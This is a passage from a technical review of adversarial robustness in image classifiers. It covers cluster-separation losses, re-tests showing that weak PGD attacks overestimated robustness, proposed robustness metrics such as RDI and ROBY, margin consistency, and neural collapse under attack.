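Training begins with cross-entropy. ClusTR then removes the last linear layer and continues with the Magnet loss, which allows a class to have several clusters. Most of their experiments use two per class, and a clustering algorithm recomputes the centres after every pass through the data. For an image with features *f*, the loss is

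$$\max\left(0,\ \alpha + \frac{\|f-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sum_{\nu}e^{-\|f-\nu\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}\right)$$

where μ is the nearest centre of the correct class, ν runs over all the centres of other classes, and σ² is the average squared distance of features from their own centres. The constant α, set to 12.5 on CIFAR-10, determines how much separation the loss requires. Suppose an image lies at a distance σ from its own centre and there is only one rival centre. The loss is then zero once the rival is at least 5.1σ away.

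Multiplying all the features by 10 also multiplies σ by 10, so a network can't lower this loss by rescaling. This is an improvement on the prototype conformity loss, but the ratio of distance to spread still doesn't measure slopes.

Alfarra and colleagues computed certified radii for a small network on two artificial datasets, using a tight estimate of *L*. Starting with cross-entropy gave larger radii than using the Magnet loss from the beginning. For image networks, they measured accuracy under PGD. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 100 steps, accuracy was 47.8% for ClusTR, 22.5% for the Magnet loss alone and 46.2% for a fast form of adversarial training. On SVHN, accuracy was 50.8% for ClusTR and 46.1% for the adversarially trained network.

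These PGD attacks followed the gradient of cross-entropy, as did the attacks that failed badly on Pang and colleagues' networks. Alfarra and colleagues claim robustness only against PGD and warn that other attacks may find weaknesses. They also built an adaptive attack that maximises the Magnet loss. When they ran it on a version of ClusTR with added adversarial training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.0% to 66.5%.

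If that attack kept the loss's cut-off at zero, it had no gradient to follow on images that meet the required separation, as with the PC loss. Pulling the features towards each wrong centre in turn, as Tramèr and colleagues did, would avoid this problem. That method would suit ClusTR well, since ClusTR also classifies images by their distance to centres.

### Why the first tests overestimated robustness

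AutoAttack's four components fail in different ways on different networks. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classified correctly in Croce and Hein's tests, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The last row shows an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues.

| Training method | Originally reported | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
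|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity | 32.32 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 33.91 | 0.28 |
| Max-Mahalanobis | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Max-Mahalanobis with adversarial training | 55.0 | 57.07 | 43.50 | 44.06 | 49.73 | 43.48 |
| Adversarial training | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |

The second row shows the largest error. PGD on cross-entropy, one of the most widely used attacks, left accuracy at 89.48%, close to the 93.52% on unaltered images. PGD on a different function reduced it to zero, so the network had no robustness at this limit.

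The function that worked is the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form it is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, the value is −2/3. It is also −2/3 for logits of 400, 200 and 100. Training that spreads the centres, and thereby inflates the logits, therefore can't make this function's gradient vanish. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

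The prototype conformity network also looked more robust than it was because its original evaluation used a weak attack. Mustafa and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps, while AutoAttack's version ran for 100 and adjusted its step size along the way. That change alone cut accuracy under attack to 8.16%, even with cross-entropy loss. The black-box Square Attack did not push accuracy below the originally reported figure, so comparing white-box with black-box results would not have raised suspicion.

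Tramèr and colleagues measured how weak attack settings affected the apparent robustness of another defence, an ensemble trained to make diverse predictions. The original ten-step PGD attack left about 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 0.01. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%, and taking 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack from three random starting points left 7%, and a different kind of attack made the ensemble misclassify the remaining images.

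They also point out that using many attacks doesn't help if the attacks are nearly the same. Mustafa and colleagues tried FGSM, MIM, PGD and another iterative variant, but all four follow the gradient of the training objective, so they are likely to fail together when that gradient is a poor guide. In the original tests, the three iterative attacks left between 27% and 33% accuracy, so their results seemed to confirm one another.

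These errors matter especially for losses that spread out class centres, because such losses change the quantities that attacks rely on. A researcher who compares several losses or settings under one fixed attack may choose the network on which that attack works worst. In Pang and colleagues' comparison, accuracy was 18.4% with random centres and 24.8% with well-spaced ones, but the well-spaced version turned out to have almost no robustness. The comparison may only have measured how much each network hindered the attack.

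AutoAttack can overestimate robustness too. Tramèr and colleagues note that it only partially succeeded against two defences that their own attacks broke completely. They argue that no fixed attack can replace one designed for the defence being tested.

### Adding separation to adversarial training

Adversarial training addresses how steeply the network's output changes, which these losses leave out. It searches for a perturbed copy of each training image and trains the network to classify it correctly. A network that succeeds can't change its output too steeply near the training images, at least in the directions the search explores. TRADES, a popular variant, directly penalises the difference between the network's output probabilities for an image and its perturbed copy.

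Separation and adversarial training can therefore complement each other: one widens the gap that an attacker has to cross, and the other limits how far a small perturbation can move the output. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness* combines them in a method called ADR (adversary divergence reduction). It splits the network at an intermediate layer, usually just after the last convolution or just before the logits, and adds four terms to adversarial training:

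- Local compactness penalises the distance between the intermediate features of an image and those of its adversarial copy.
- Global compactness pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes.
- A confidence term rewards outputs close to a corner of the probability simplex.
- A smoothness term penalises differences between the output probabilities for an image and its adversarial copy.

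Global compactness alone would have the same weakness as the centre losses. Local compactness and the smoothness term address it by limiting how much the network magnifies a perturbation. They don't certify robustness, because the search may have missed a perturbation that moves the features farther.

The global term gives a pair of images from the same class a weight of 1 and a pair from different classes a weight of −0.01. With ten equally common classes, about nine in ten random pairs come from different classes, so the total weight on pulling pairs together is roughly 11 times the total weight on pushing them apart. ADR therefore mainly makes classes compact and relies on the classification loss to keep them apart. In the reported experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, these terms improved both PGD-based adversarial training and TRADES, on unaltered images and under PGD attacks.

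The table compares networks with neither ingredient, one or both to show how much each contributes. It gives the percentage accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from three of the original studies. For adversarial training, Alfarra and colleagues use a fast form of TRADES that takes only one gradient step per image.

| Study and limit | Neither | Separation only | Adversarial training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
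| Mustafa and colleagues, 0.02 | 6.6 | 39.3 | 48.5 | 58.5 |
| Pang and colleagues, 8/255 | 3.6 | 24.8 | 53.9 | 55.0 |
| Alfarra and colleagues, 8/255 | 0.0 | 47.8 | 43.4 | 74.0 |

In re-tests, both methods in the first two rows ended up near zero at 8/255, so their figures for separation alone are unreliable. The gains in the last column were measured with the same kinds of attack as those figures, so they could be inflated too.

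Pang and colleagues reported that adding the Max-Mahalanobis loss to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, to 55.0%. When Croce and Hein re-tested the combined network with AutoAttack, its accuracy fell by 11.5 points to 43.48%. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained without a separation loss, lost only 3 points. If the cross-entropy network in Pang and colleagues' comparison also lost about 3 points, it would have kept about 51%, and adding the separation loss would have made the network less robust. Croce and Hein did not test that network, so the true difference is unknown.

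The comparison between the result of 43.48% with separation and Mądry and colleagues' 44.04% is also inconclusive. The network with separation was a small 32-layer ResNet, while the other was much wider. Larger networks are not always more robust, but the comparison mixes the effect of the loss with that of the architecture.

Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of a new defence with adversarial training are less robust than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training needs an attack that finds strong adversarial images. If the new defence weakens that attack, the network trains on weak adversarial images and doesn't learn to resist strong ones.

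Adding PGD-based adversarial training raised the accuracy of Mustafa and colleagues' network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 90.45% to 91.89%. For Pang and colleagues, it lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 81.8% or 83.0%, depending on the attack used in training. Strong adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so the increase suggests that Mustafa and colleagues' adversarial training examples may have been weak.

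The largest claimed benefit, 74.0% for ClusTR with quick TRADES, deserves the most caution. Even the 66.5% that remained after the adaptive attack is higher than any CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 in Croce and Hein's study, where the best network reached 59.53% with additional training images. ClusTR's accuracy on unaltered images was 91.03%. Croce and Hein's main tests at this limit included seven networks with more than 89.9% accuracy on unaltered images. Several of these had reported robust accuracies of around 60% or more, but none of the seven exceeded 36.64% under AutoAttack.

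Mao and colleagues (2019) achieved a more modest gain, which held up when retested, by adding a triplet loss to adversarial training. This loss requires an image's features to be closer, by a set margin, to those of another image from its class than to those of an image from a different class. Croce and Hein measured 47.41% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 2.6 points below the reported figure. Mądry and colleagues' network has the same architecture and kept 44.04% accuracy, so separation may have added about 3 points.

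Even this difference can't confidently be attributed to separation, because the two groups trained their networks independently. A ResNet-50 from a public software library, trained with ordinary adversarial training, kept 49.25% accuracy in the same tests, so changes in the training procedure can evidently matter as much as a separation loss. The tested results support adding separation to adversarial training as a possible small improvement, but not using it as a replacement, since the two re-tested methods that tried this lost practically all their accuracy.

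## Whether measured separation predicts robustness

A proper robustness test takes strong attacks and a lot of computing time. Several researchers have therefore tried to estimate robustness from a network's outputs for unaltered images. If the cluster argument works in practice, networks whose clusters are tighter and farther apart should withstand attacks better, even when nobody knows their Lipschitz constants.

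### The Robustness Difference Index

Song and colleagues' *RDI* proposes a metric called the Robustness Difference Index. It groups the output vectors of the test images by predicted class. IntraD is the intra-class spread, averaged over the classes, and InterD is the average distance of the class centres from their mean, the overall centre. The index is

$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{\mathrm{InterD} - \mathrm{IntraD}}{\max(\mathrm{InterD},\ \mathrm{IntraD})}$$

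It lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value should mean a more robust network. Song and colleagues describe the vectors as penultimate-layer features, but give them one entry per class, which fits logits better.

Suppose three classes have their centres at (6, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 6). The overall centre is (2, 2, 2), and each class centre is 4.90 away from it. With an average spread of 2, the RDI is (4.90 − 2)/4.90, or 0.59. A spread of 1 raises it to 0.80, and a spread of 6 lowers it to −0.18. When the distance (InterD) is larger than the spread (IntraD), as it was in all the experiments, the RDI is 1 minus the ratio of spread to distance.

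Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change this ratio, so the RDI avoids the scaling problem of raw logit margins. But the RDI can still change when the classifier's predictions stay the same. Suppose the network adds 3 to every logit for half of the images in each class and subtracts 3 for the other half. Softmax is unaffected by such shifts, so all probabilities and decision boundaries stay the same. The class centres don't move either, because the shifts cancel out within each class. But the average spread can rise from 2 to about 5.6, which lowers the RDI from 0.59 to −0.12.

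The RDI is also an average over unaltered images, so it can miss both outliers and steep changes close to an image.

### ROBY

An earlier metric comes from *ROBY* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020). For each pair of classes *i* and *j*, it computes

$$s_i + s_j - d_{ij}$$

where *s* is the average distance of a class's vectors from their centre and *d* is the distance between the two centres. Lower values should mean more robustness. (The printed formula uses 1 − *s* instead of *s*, but the published algorithm uses *s*, which is the only version that fits this claim.) In the three-class example with a spread of 2, the centres are 8.49 apart, so each pair has a value of −4.49. The metric then rescales the values so that the network's lowest becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, and averages them.

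*RDI* objects that this rescaling is done separately for each network, so scores are not comparable across networks. For example, if three pairs have values of −10, −8 and −4, the rescaled values are 0, 0.33 and 1, and the score is 0.44. A network with values of 2, 4 and 8 gets the same score, although its clusters are much wider relative to the distances between them.

ROBY also has to compare every pair of classes, or 19,900 pairs for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. It took 220 seconds on that dataset, while the RDI took 9. Across all five image datasets, the RDI took an average of 4.4 seconds per network and a PGD attack took 133 seconds.

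Chen and colleagues tested ROBY on ten networks for each of the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. Ranking the networks by ROBY score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by PGD's success rate, under both the l2 and l-infinity norms. The correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.98.

This agreement disappeared when Song and colleagues computed ROBY for six networks on each of the same datasets. By their published figures, ROBY ordered only 22 of 45 pairs of networks correctly, about as many as expected by chance. On MNIST, MobileNetV2 had the best ROBY score in the original study but the worst in the later one, where it was the second most robust network. The later study was not an exact replication, because it applied the rescaling at more steps. Even so, ROBY's history is a reason not to rely on a perfect ordering in the study that introduces a metric, and the main evidence for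 the RDI is of that kind.

### How well the RDI orders networks

Song and colleagues tested six network architectures on each of four image datasets, and seven on Tiny ImageNet, where they added a vision transformer. They attacked these networks with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, Square Attack and R-FGSM, a variant of FGSM that starts with a random step. They also tested five speech recognition networks on SpeechCommands with an attack designed for audio. The table shows the networks with the lowest and highest RDI on each dataset. For images, accuracy under attack is the average over the four attacks.

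| Dataset | Lowest RDI | Accuracy under attack | Highest RDI | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.587 (AlexNet) | 21.8% | 0.732 (ResNet101) | 50.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.387 (MobileNetV2) | 13.1% | 0.629 (DenseNet121) | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.395 (MobileNetV2) | 8.9% | 0.485 (AlexNet) | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.124 (AlexNet) | 12.3% | 0.393 (DenseNet161) | 21.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.021 (AlexNet) | 8.1% | 0.355 (vision transformer) | 25.4% |
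| SpeechCommands | 0.431 (M5 with attention) | 19.3% | 0.628 (transformer) | 48.0% |

On every dataset, ranking the networks by RDI gave exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy under attack. With six networks, the probability of a match by chance is 1 in 720, so luck can't plausibly explain all these matches. The RDI also reflects more than the architecture, since AlexNet had the lowest RDI on MNIST and CIFAR-100 but the highest on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under attack followed the same pattern.

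The RDI does not measure how robust a network is in absolute terms. An RDI of 0.587 corresponded to 21.8% accuracy on MNIST, while an RDI of 0.355 corresponded to 25.4% on Tiny ImageNet. The perturbation limits and the distances between classes in the raw data differ between datasets.

The results for individual attacks did not always follow the RDI order. On CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 had a higher RDI than AlexNet (0.158 compared with 0.124), but Square Attack fooled it slightly more often (85.5% compared with 84.9%), and so did the Carlini-Wagner attack (81.2% compared with 80.2%). PGD fooled AlexNet more often (92.5% compared with 88.2%). One pair of models was also out of order in each of two other cases, the Carlini-Wagner attack on Fashion-MNIST and Square Attack on CIFAR-10. The other 16 combinations of attack and image dataset matched the order.

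All four swaps were between neighbouring networks with similar results, so they are minor. But they show that the perfect match depends partly on which attacks go into the average. PGD and R-FGSM gave almost the same success rates on the four smaller image datasets, so attacks of one type had about half the weight in that average.

### Weak attacks and clean accuracy

Networks trained without adversarial examples, like those in these comparisons, usually lose nearly all their accuracy at the limits used on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Yet ResNet101 kept 48.8% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with a limit of 0.3. In Li and colleagues' tests of the PC loss, an ordinary MNIST network kept only 0.8% at the same limit.

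The attack settings on CIFAR-10 explain some of the apparent robustness. PGD took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move each pixel value by at most 0.025 from its starting point, a quarter of the allowed 0.1. It could have produced larger perturbations if it started at a random point instead of the original image, but most of a large perturbation would then have been random noise. The Carlini-Wagner attack took only 50 steps on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10, although even 100 had been too few against Li and colleagues' undefended MNIST network.

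The results also fail a usual check on white-box attacks, which is that they should succeed at least as often as black-box ones. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the black-box Square Attack succeeded more often than PGD against each of the 18 networks, even though it ran for only 200 iterations on CIFAR-10.

The published accuracies therefore overstate robustness, and many of the true values may be close to zero. The ranking could still be meaningful, because an attack that stops early is a little like an attack with a smaller limit. The RDI may therefore reflect real differences in how easily small changes affect these networks. Square Attack uses no gradients and mostly agrees with the ranking, which makes it less likely that the RDI only measures gradient masking. A re-test with AutoAttack at several smaller limits would give much better evidence than the published tests.

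On the harder datasets, clean accuracy (the accuracy on unaltered images) ranks the networks in nearly the same order as the RDI. On CIFAR-100, where it rises from 65.5% to 73.6%, the order is identical, so clean accuracy predicts the ranking under attack as well as the RDI does. On Tiny ImageNet, only one pair of networks is out of order. The success rates also seem to count images that the network got wrong without any attack, which favours accurate networks. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy corrects for this. The correction leaves the ranking on CIFAR-100 unchanged and swaps one pair on Tiny ImageNet.

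On the other image datasets, the RDI is more informative than clean accuracy. AlexNet was the least accurate of the six networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but the most accurate under attack, and it had the highest RDI.

### Comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks

A useful metric should distinguish adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones, since these differ far more in robustness than two ordinary networks usually do. Song and colleagues report that almost all their adversarially trained image networks had a higher RDI than ordinary networks of the same architecture. Someone choosing between networks would also need the metric to work across architectures.

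ROBY fails that test on CIFAR-10. In Chen and colleagues' results, an ordinary ResNet101 scored 0.209, where lower is better. Only one of the ten adversarially trained networks did better, a ResNet101 with 0.206, and the other nine scored between 0.308 and 0.600. Architecture affected ROBY far more than adversarial training did. Adversarial training improved ResNet50's score by only 0.0005 and made MobileNetV2's slightly worse, while ordinary networks ranged from 0.209 to 0.627.

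But the adversarial training may have been weak. Chen and colleagues used a PGD limit of 1.0 and a step size of 2 on CIFAR-10, so every full step took each pixel value to the edge of the allowed range. They also don't report attack results for the adversarially trained networks, so the actual improvement in robustness is unknown.

Song and colleagues suggest using the RDI in training. Training with the Max-Mahalanobis loss is already similar, and a network that fits this loss should have a high RDI, but one such network had no robustness under AutoAttack. A metric that ranks ordinary networks correctly may stop predicting robustness once networks are trained to optimize the quantity it measures.

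### The spread of an unfamiliar class

In *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki (2019) train a network on all classes but one, then measure how images of the missing class cluster in its output probabilities. They reason that a network with good features should describe all images of the missing class in a similar way, for example all pandas as partly bear and partly zebra.

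For *n* images with probability vectors $z_j$ and centre *G*, their metric is

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|z_j - G\|^2\right)^{1/2}$$

Kotyan and colleagues call this measure the Davies-Bouldin metric, after an established index of cluster quality. Unlike that index, it does not include the distance between clusters. Lower values should mean better features.

They repeated the procedure for each class and compared the results with the average l2 size of adversarial perturbations for that class. With 12 networks and five attacks, they obtained 60 correlations. All were negative, so classes with tighter clusters tended to need larger perturbations. But each correlation used only ten classes, and only 11 had a p-value below 0.05. Five of those came from a single network. The tests also overlap, because each network's five correlations use the same ten cluster values and some of the attacks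 are very similar. The results are weak evidence that classes with tighter clusters are more robust within one network, and they are little help in judging which of two networks is more robust.

An uninformative network can also score perfectly. If it gives every known class the same probability for every unfamiliar image, the spread is zero. Label smoothing improved the metric for all eight networks on CIFAR-10, but that technique is designed to make outputs less confident.

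### Where distances mislead

Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models*, tested directly whether distances in feature space predict robustness. For 12 ImageNet networks, they measured the distances between images of the same class and between images of different classes. They then computed the overlap

$$(\mu_{intra} + \sigma_{intra}) - (\mu_{inter} + \sigma_{inter})$$

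where μ is the mean distance and σ the standard deviation. They defined robustness as accuracy on corrupted images, such as blurred or foggy ones, divided by accuracy on clean images.

The overlap explained at most 29% of the variation in robustness, and Ho and colleagues concluded that intra- and inter-class distances are not suitable as a direct indicator of robustness. According to their published figures, clean accuracy alone explains about 71% of the variation, and it is available for almost every network.

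This result doesn't refute the RDI. Corruptions such as fog aren't designed to fool a particular network, so robustness to them can differ from robustness to attacks. The overlap also depends on the scale of the features. It is a difference between distances, so multiplying all features by 10 makes it ten times as large but leaves the RDI unchanged.

Ho and colleagues got better results by clustering the features without using the class labels. They measured purity, the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster. They then combined the purity scores from two clustering algorithms and divided by clean accuracy. The resulting measure explained 87% of the variation in robustness to corruption. For adversarial attacks, it explained 66% with DeepFool, which searches for a nearby decision boundary, and 44% with FGSM. These figures apply to a favourable range of perturbation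 sizes. Cluster structure evidently predicts robustness to some extent, but less well for attacks than for corruptions.

In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (May 2026), Khaitan and Banerjee compared ordinary ImageNet networks with untrained ones. They also trained one network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. The table shows the average distances between activation vectors from different classes and from the same class. The last column gives the difference as a percentage of the distance between classes.

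| Network | Training | Between classes | Within a class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | None | 13.6 | 13.4 | 1.7% |
| InceptionV3 | Random labels | 29.6 | 29.3 | 1.1% |
| InceptionV3 | Normal labels | 15.7 | 15.5 | 1.2% |
| ResNet50 | None | 21.1 | 20.7 | 1.9% |
| ResNet50 | Normal labels | 13.7 | 13.3 | 3.1% |
| ViT-B/32 (vision transformer) | None | 30.9 | 28.1 | 8.8% |
| ViT-B/32 (vision transformer) | Normal labels | 24.3 | 18.1 | 25.5% |

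Training on random labels gave InceptionV3 almost twice the inter-class distance that normal training did. The untrained ResNet50 and vision transformer also had larger inter-class distances than their trained versions. The distances within a class were almost as large in most cases, so the classes still overlapped heavily.

When the spread is taken into account, the trained ResNet50 and vision transformer have larger relative differences than their untrained versions. Among the InceptionV3 networks, the untrained one still has the largest relative difference. These measurements are distances between pairs of vectors, so they do not give the networks' RDI.

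Khaitan and Banerjee were interested in robustness to changes in the kind of image, such as cartoons instead of photographs, and ran no attacks. Song and colleagues recommend the RDI only for networks with reasonable accuracy, so the comparison also goes beyond its intended use. But it shows that a large distance between classes need not come from learning anything useful about them.

### Margin consistency

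Ngnawé and colleagues study individual images within one network instead of comparing networks. They call a network margin-consistent if, for any two inputs,

$$d_{in}(x_1) \le d_{in}(x_2) \iff d_{out}(x_1) \le d_{out}(x_2)$$

where $d_{in}$ is the input margin and $d_{out}$ the logit margin. Sorting images by logit margin then gives the same order as sorting them by distance to the decision boundary.

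They prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for identifying fragile images from their logit margins. In a margin-consistent network, for every attack limit ε, some logit threshold separates the images with an input margin of at most ε from the rest. If the logit margins of two images are in the opposite order to their input margins, no logit threshold classifies both images correctly for an ε between those input margins.

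Real networks meet this condition only approximately. Ngnawé and colleagues use the Kendall rank correlation, τ, to measure how closely they meet it. τ is the share of image pairs that have the same order under both margins minus the share that have opposite orders. If four images have input margins of 1, 2, 3 and 4 brightness steps and logit margins of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 2, five of the six pairs have the same order, so τ is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67.

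To estimate input margins, they ran the FAB attack without limiting the perturbation size on all 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attack can only overestimate the true margins, but its estimates of robust accuracy at 8/255 were close to AutoAttack's, differing by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

| Adversarially trained networks | Number | Kendall correlation |
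|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, without the two exceptions | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, the two exceptions | 2 | 0.28 and 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

In most of these networks, the logit margin is a good but imperfect guide to which images are fragile. For the 30 networks in the first and third rows, a threshold that caught 95% of the fragile images at 8/255 also flagged 12% to 33% of the robust ones. For the two exceptions, such a threshold flagged about 83% of the robust images, so the margin is almost useless there.

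Both exceptions come from training methods designed to enlarge input margins directly, one by Ding and colleagues and the other by Xu and colleagues. Ding and colleagues' method does not always destroy the relationship, since a network they trained for l2 robustness had a correlation of 0.66.

A low correlation doesn't mean that a network is fragile. Xu and colleagues' network had a low correlation, but its robust accuracy of 63.9% was the third highest of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks. Conversely, one CIFAR-100 network had a correlation of 0.83 but only 19.0% robust accuracy. Margin consistency therefore concerns the order of images by distance from the boundary, not the distances themselves.

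Differences in the last layer's weights explain little of the failure. Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the logit margin with the exact distance to the boundary in feature space, but the two correlations rose only from 0.28 to 0.32 and from 0.43 to 0.45. They also trained a small extra network to predict input margins from the features, using estimated margins for 5,000 images. Its predictions raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62, so the features contain information about distance that the logit margin lacks.

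Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the layers up to the features stretch distances towards the boundary by about the same factor for every image. A Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee this, because it only sets a maximum for that factor. Suppose the logit margin can fall by at most 1 for each unit of distance. An image at distance 1 could then have a margin of 0.9, while another at distance 2 has a margin of 0.5.

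The stretching factor also differs between networks. The logit threshold for catching 95% of fragile CIFAR-10 images ranged from 1.20 in one network to 11.04 in another. An image with a logit margin of 5 would count as robust in the first and fragile in the second. The first network was more robust, with 51.1% robust accuracy compared with 36.9% for the second.

Finding the threshold therefore still requires attacks, but only on a small sample. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random test images per network, chose the logit threshold that best matched the results, and applied it to the whole test set. This gave accurate estimates of robust accuracy for the strongly margin-consistent networks but not for the two exceptions.

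All these networks had adversarial training, so the results don't carry over to the ordinary networks in the RDI tests. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that sorting images by input margin may mean little when every image is close to the boundary.

The method also has limits against an attacker who knows about it. The threshold would have flagged nearly all the adversarial images from the FAB attack, because they lay just across the boundary and so had very small logit margins. An attacker with a larger perturbation limit could push an image farther into the wrong class until its logit margin exceeded the threshold. Ngnawé and colleagues leave attacks designed against the method to future work.

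They also warn that very tight clusters could make logit margins less informative. If all images of a class had the same features, they would also have the same logit margin, so the margin could not show which images were fragile. The logits within each class would also have zero spread, so the RDI would reach its maximum of 1.

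## When clusters are nearly perfect and the classifier is still fragile

If training continues well after a network has classified every training image correctly, the features of each class can shrink almost to a single point, with the class centres as far apart as their lengths allow. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this state in 2020 and named it neural collapse. If a collapsed network is still fragile, loose or badly placed clusters can't be the reason.

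### The geometry of collapse

Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, lists four properties of the collapsed state:

- The features of every training image converge to the centre of its class.
- Measured from the overall centre, all class centres have the same length, and every pair forms the same angle, which is the largest that *K* centres can share. Its cosine is −1/(*K* − 1). Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame.
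- The last layer's weight vectors point in the same directions as the class centres.
- The network predicts the class whose centre is closest to the features.

With three classes, the cosine between any two class centres is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees. Centres of length 1 can lie at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Any two are √3 (about 1.73) apart, and the boundary between them is 0.87 from each. Since the spread is zero, the nearest-centre certificate gives every training image a radius of 0.87/*L*, where *L* is the Lipschitz constant from pixels to features. With ten classes, the angle is 96.4 degrees, the centres are 1.49 apart and the radius is 0.75/*L*.

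Kothapalli also reviews proofs of why training leads to this arrangement. Replacing all the outputs of a class with their average never raises the average cross-entropy loss, so the loss favours collapse to a point. If the logit vectors have a maximum length, the loss is lowest when they form a simplex. For three classes and a maximum length of 1, the best logits for an image of the first class are (0.82, −0.41, −0.41).

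Most of these proofs treat the features as free variables that training can place anywhere, regardless of the images, so they can't bound *L*.

### Leaping from one corner to another

Papyan and colleagues suggested that collapse helps a network withstand adversarial attacks. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The team trained a ResNet18 and a VGG11 for 400 passes through the data, long enough for the features of the training images to collapse. On the CIFAR datasets, their main attack was PGD with ten steps and an l-infinity limit of 8/255.

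The attack reduced the ordinary networks' accuracy to 0%. When Su and colleagues grouped the perturbed CIFAR-10 images by their correct class, neither the tight clusters nor the simplex remained. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely affected either.

Su and colleagues then grouped the perturbed images by the class the network predicted, and much of the structure reappeared. The features had moved from their own cluster to almost the same direction as the centre of a wrong class, which they call "cluster leaping". They describe the remaining deviation as small and give 0.2 radians, or 11.4 degrees, as a reference value, compared with 96.4 degrees between the original centres.

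An untargeted attack can send many images to a few classes and none to others, which distorts measurements of the simplex. Su and colleagues therefore also ran a targeted attack that pushed images from each class towards the next class in the list, so that every class received the same number of images. The attack succeeded on every image. The centres of the perturbed classes were again at nearly equal angles and close to their original directions, but they varied in length, and the features were more spread out.

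These jumps imply a large Lipschitz constant. If the ten centres have length 1, an attack that changed no pixel value by more than 8/255 moved features by roughly 1.49, about 47 times that limit. With a constant that large, the nearest-centre certificate could cover l-infinity changes of at most about 4/255. The features also moved far past the boundary, so a check for small output margins could miss many of these attacked images.

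The test concerns training images because collapse occurs mainly in the training set. Su and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that the features of test images do not collapse in the same way.

### Looser clusters after adversarial training

Su and colleagues also trained the same architectures on PGD examples until they classified all unaltered and perturbed training images correctly. The features collapsed here too, with the unaltered images forming one simplex and the perturbed images forming another with the same directions. Perturbing an image now left its features near the corner for its own class, instead of moving them to another corner as in an ordinary network.

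The clusters were looser than in ordinary training, and the perturbed images were more spread out than the unaltered ones. This is expected, because adversarial training has to gather a whole neighbourhood of each image around the class centre, and the attack searches that neighbourhood for copies that the network handles badly.

A network with looser clusters can be more robust because the certified radius also depends on *L*. In the three-class simplex, a network with no spread and *L* = 20 has a certified radius of 0.043. A second network, with outputs up to 0.3 from their centres and *L* = 2, has a certified radius of at least (0.87 − 0.3)/2, or about 0.28. The second network would score worse on any measure of cluster tightness, but its certified radius is more than six times as large.

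The TRADES variant of adversarial training did not produce collapse. By Su and colleagues' measures, its features were about ten times as far from collapse as those of ordinary adversarial training, and they did not approach a simplex even after the training loss had fallen close to zero. Collapse is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

The simplex seen in adversarial training did not appear for perturbed test images, and the robust networks classified fewer than 40% of them correctly.

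### Class centres in earlier layers

The collapsed networks kept some information about the correct class. Su and colleagues computed class centres in the earlier layers of ordinary networks and assigned each perturbed image to the nearest one. In the early layers, this rule correctly classified about 40% of the adversarial images that the full network got wrong. The perturbation's effect builds up through the later layers, where unaltered images cluster most tightly.

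Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, built a classifier on a similar idea. It compares an image's features with the class centres at several depths and flags the image as adversarial if the similarity is too low. It then classifies each flagged image by a vote among three middle layers. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 4.9% to 46.1% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 92.2% to 80.0%.

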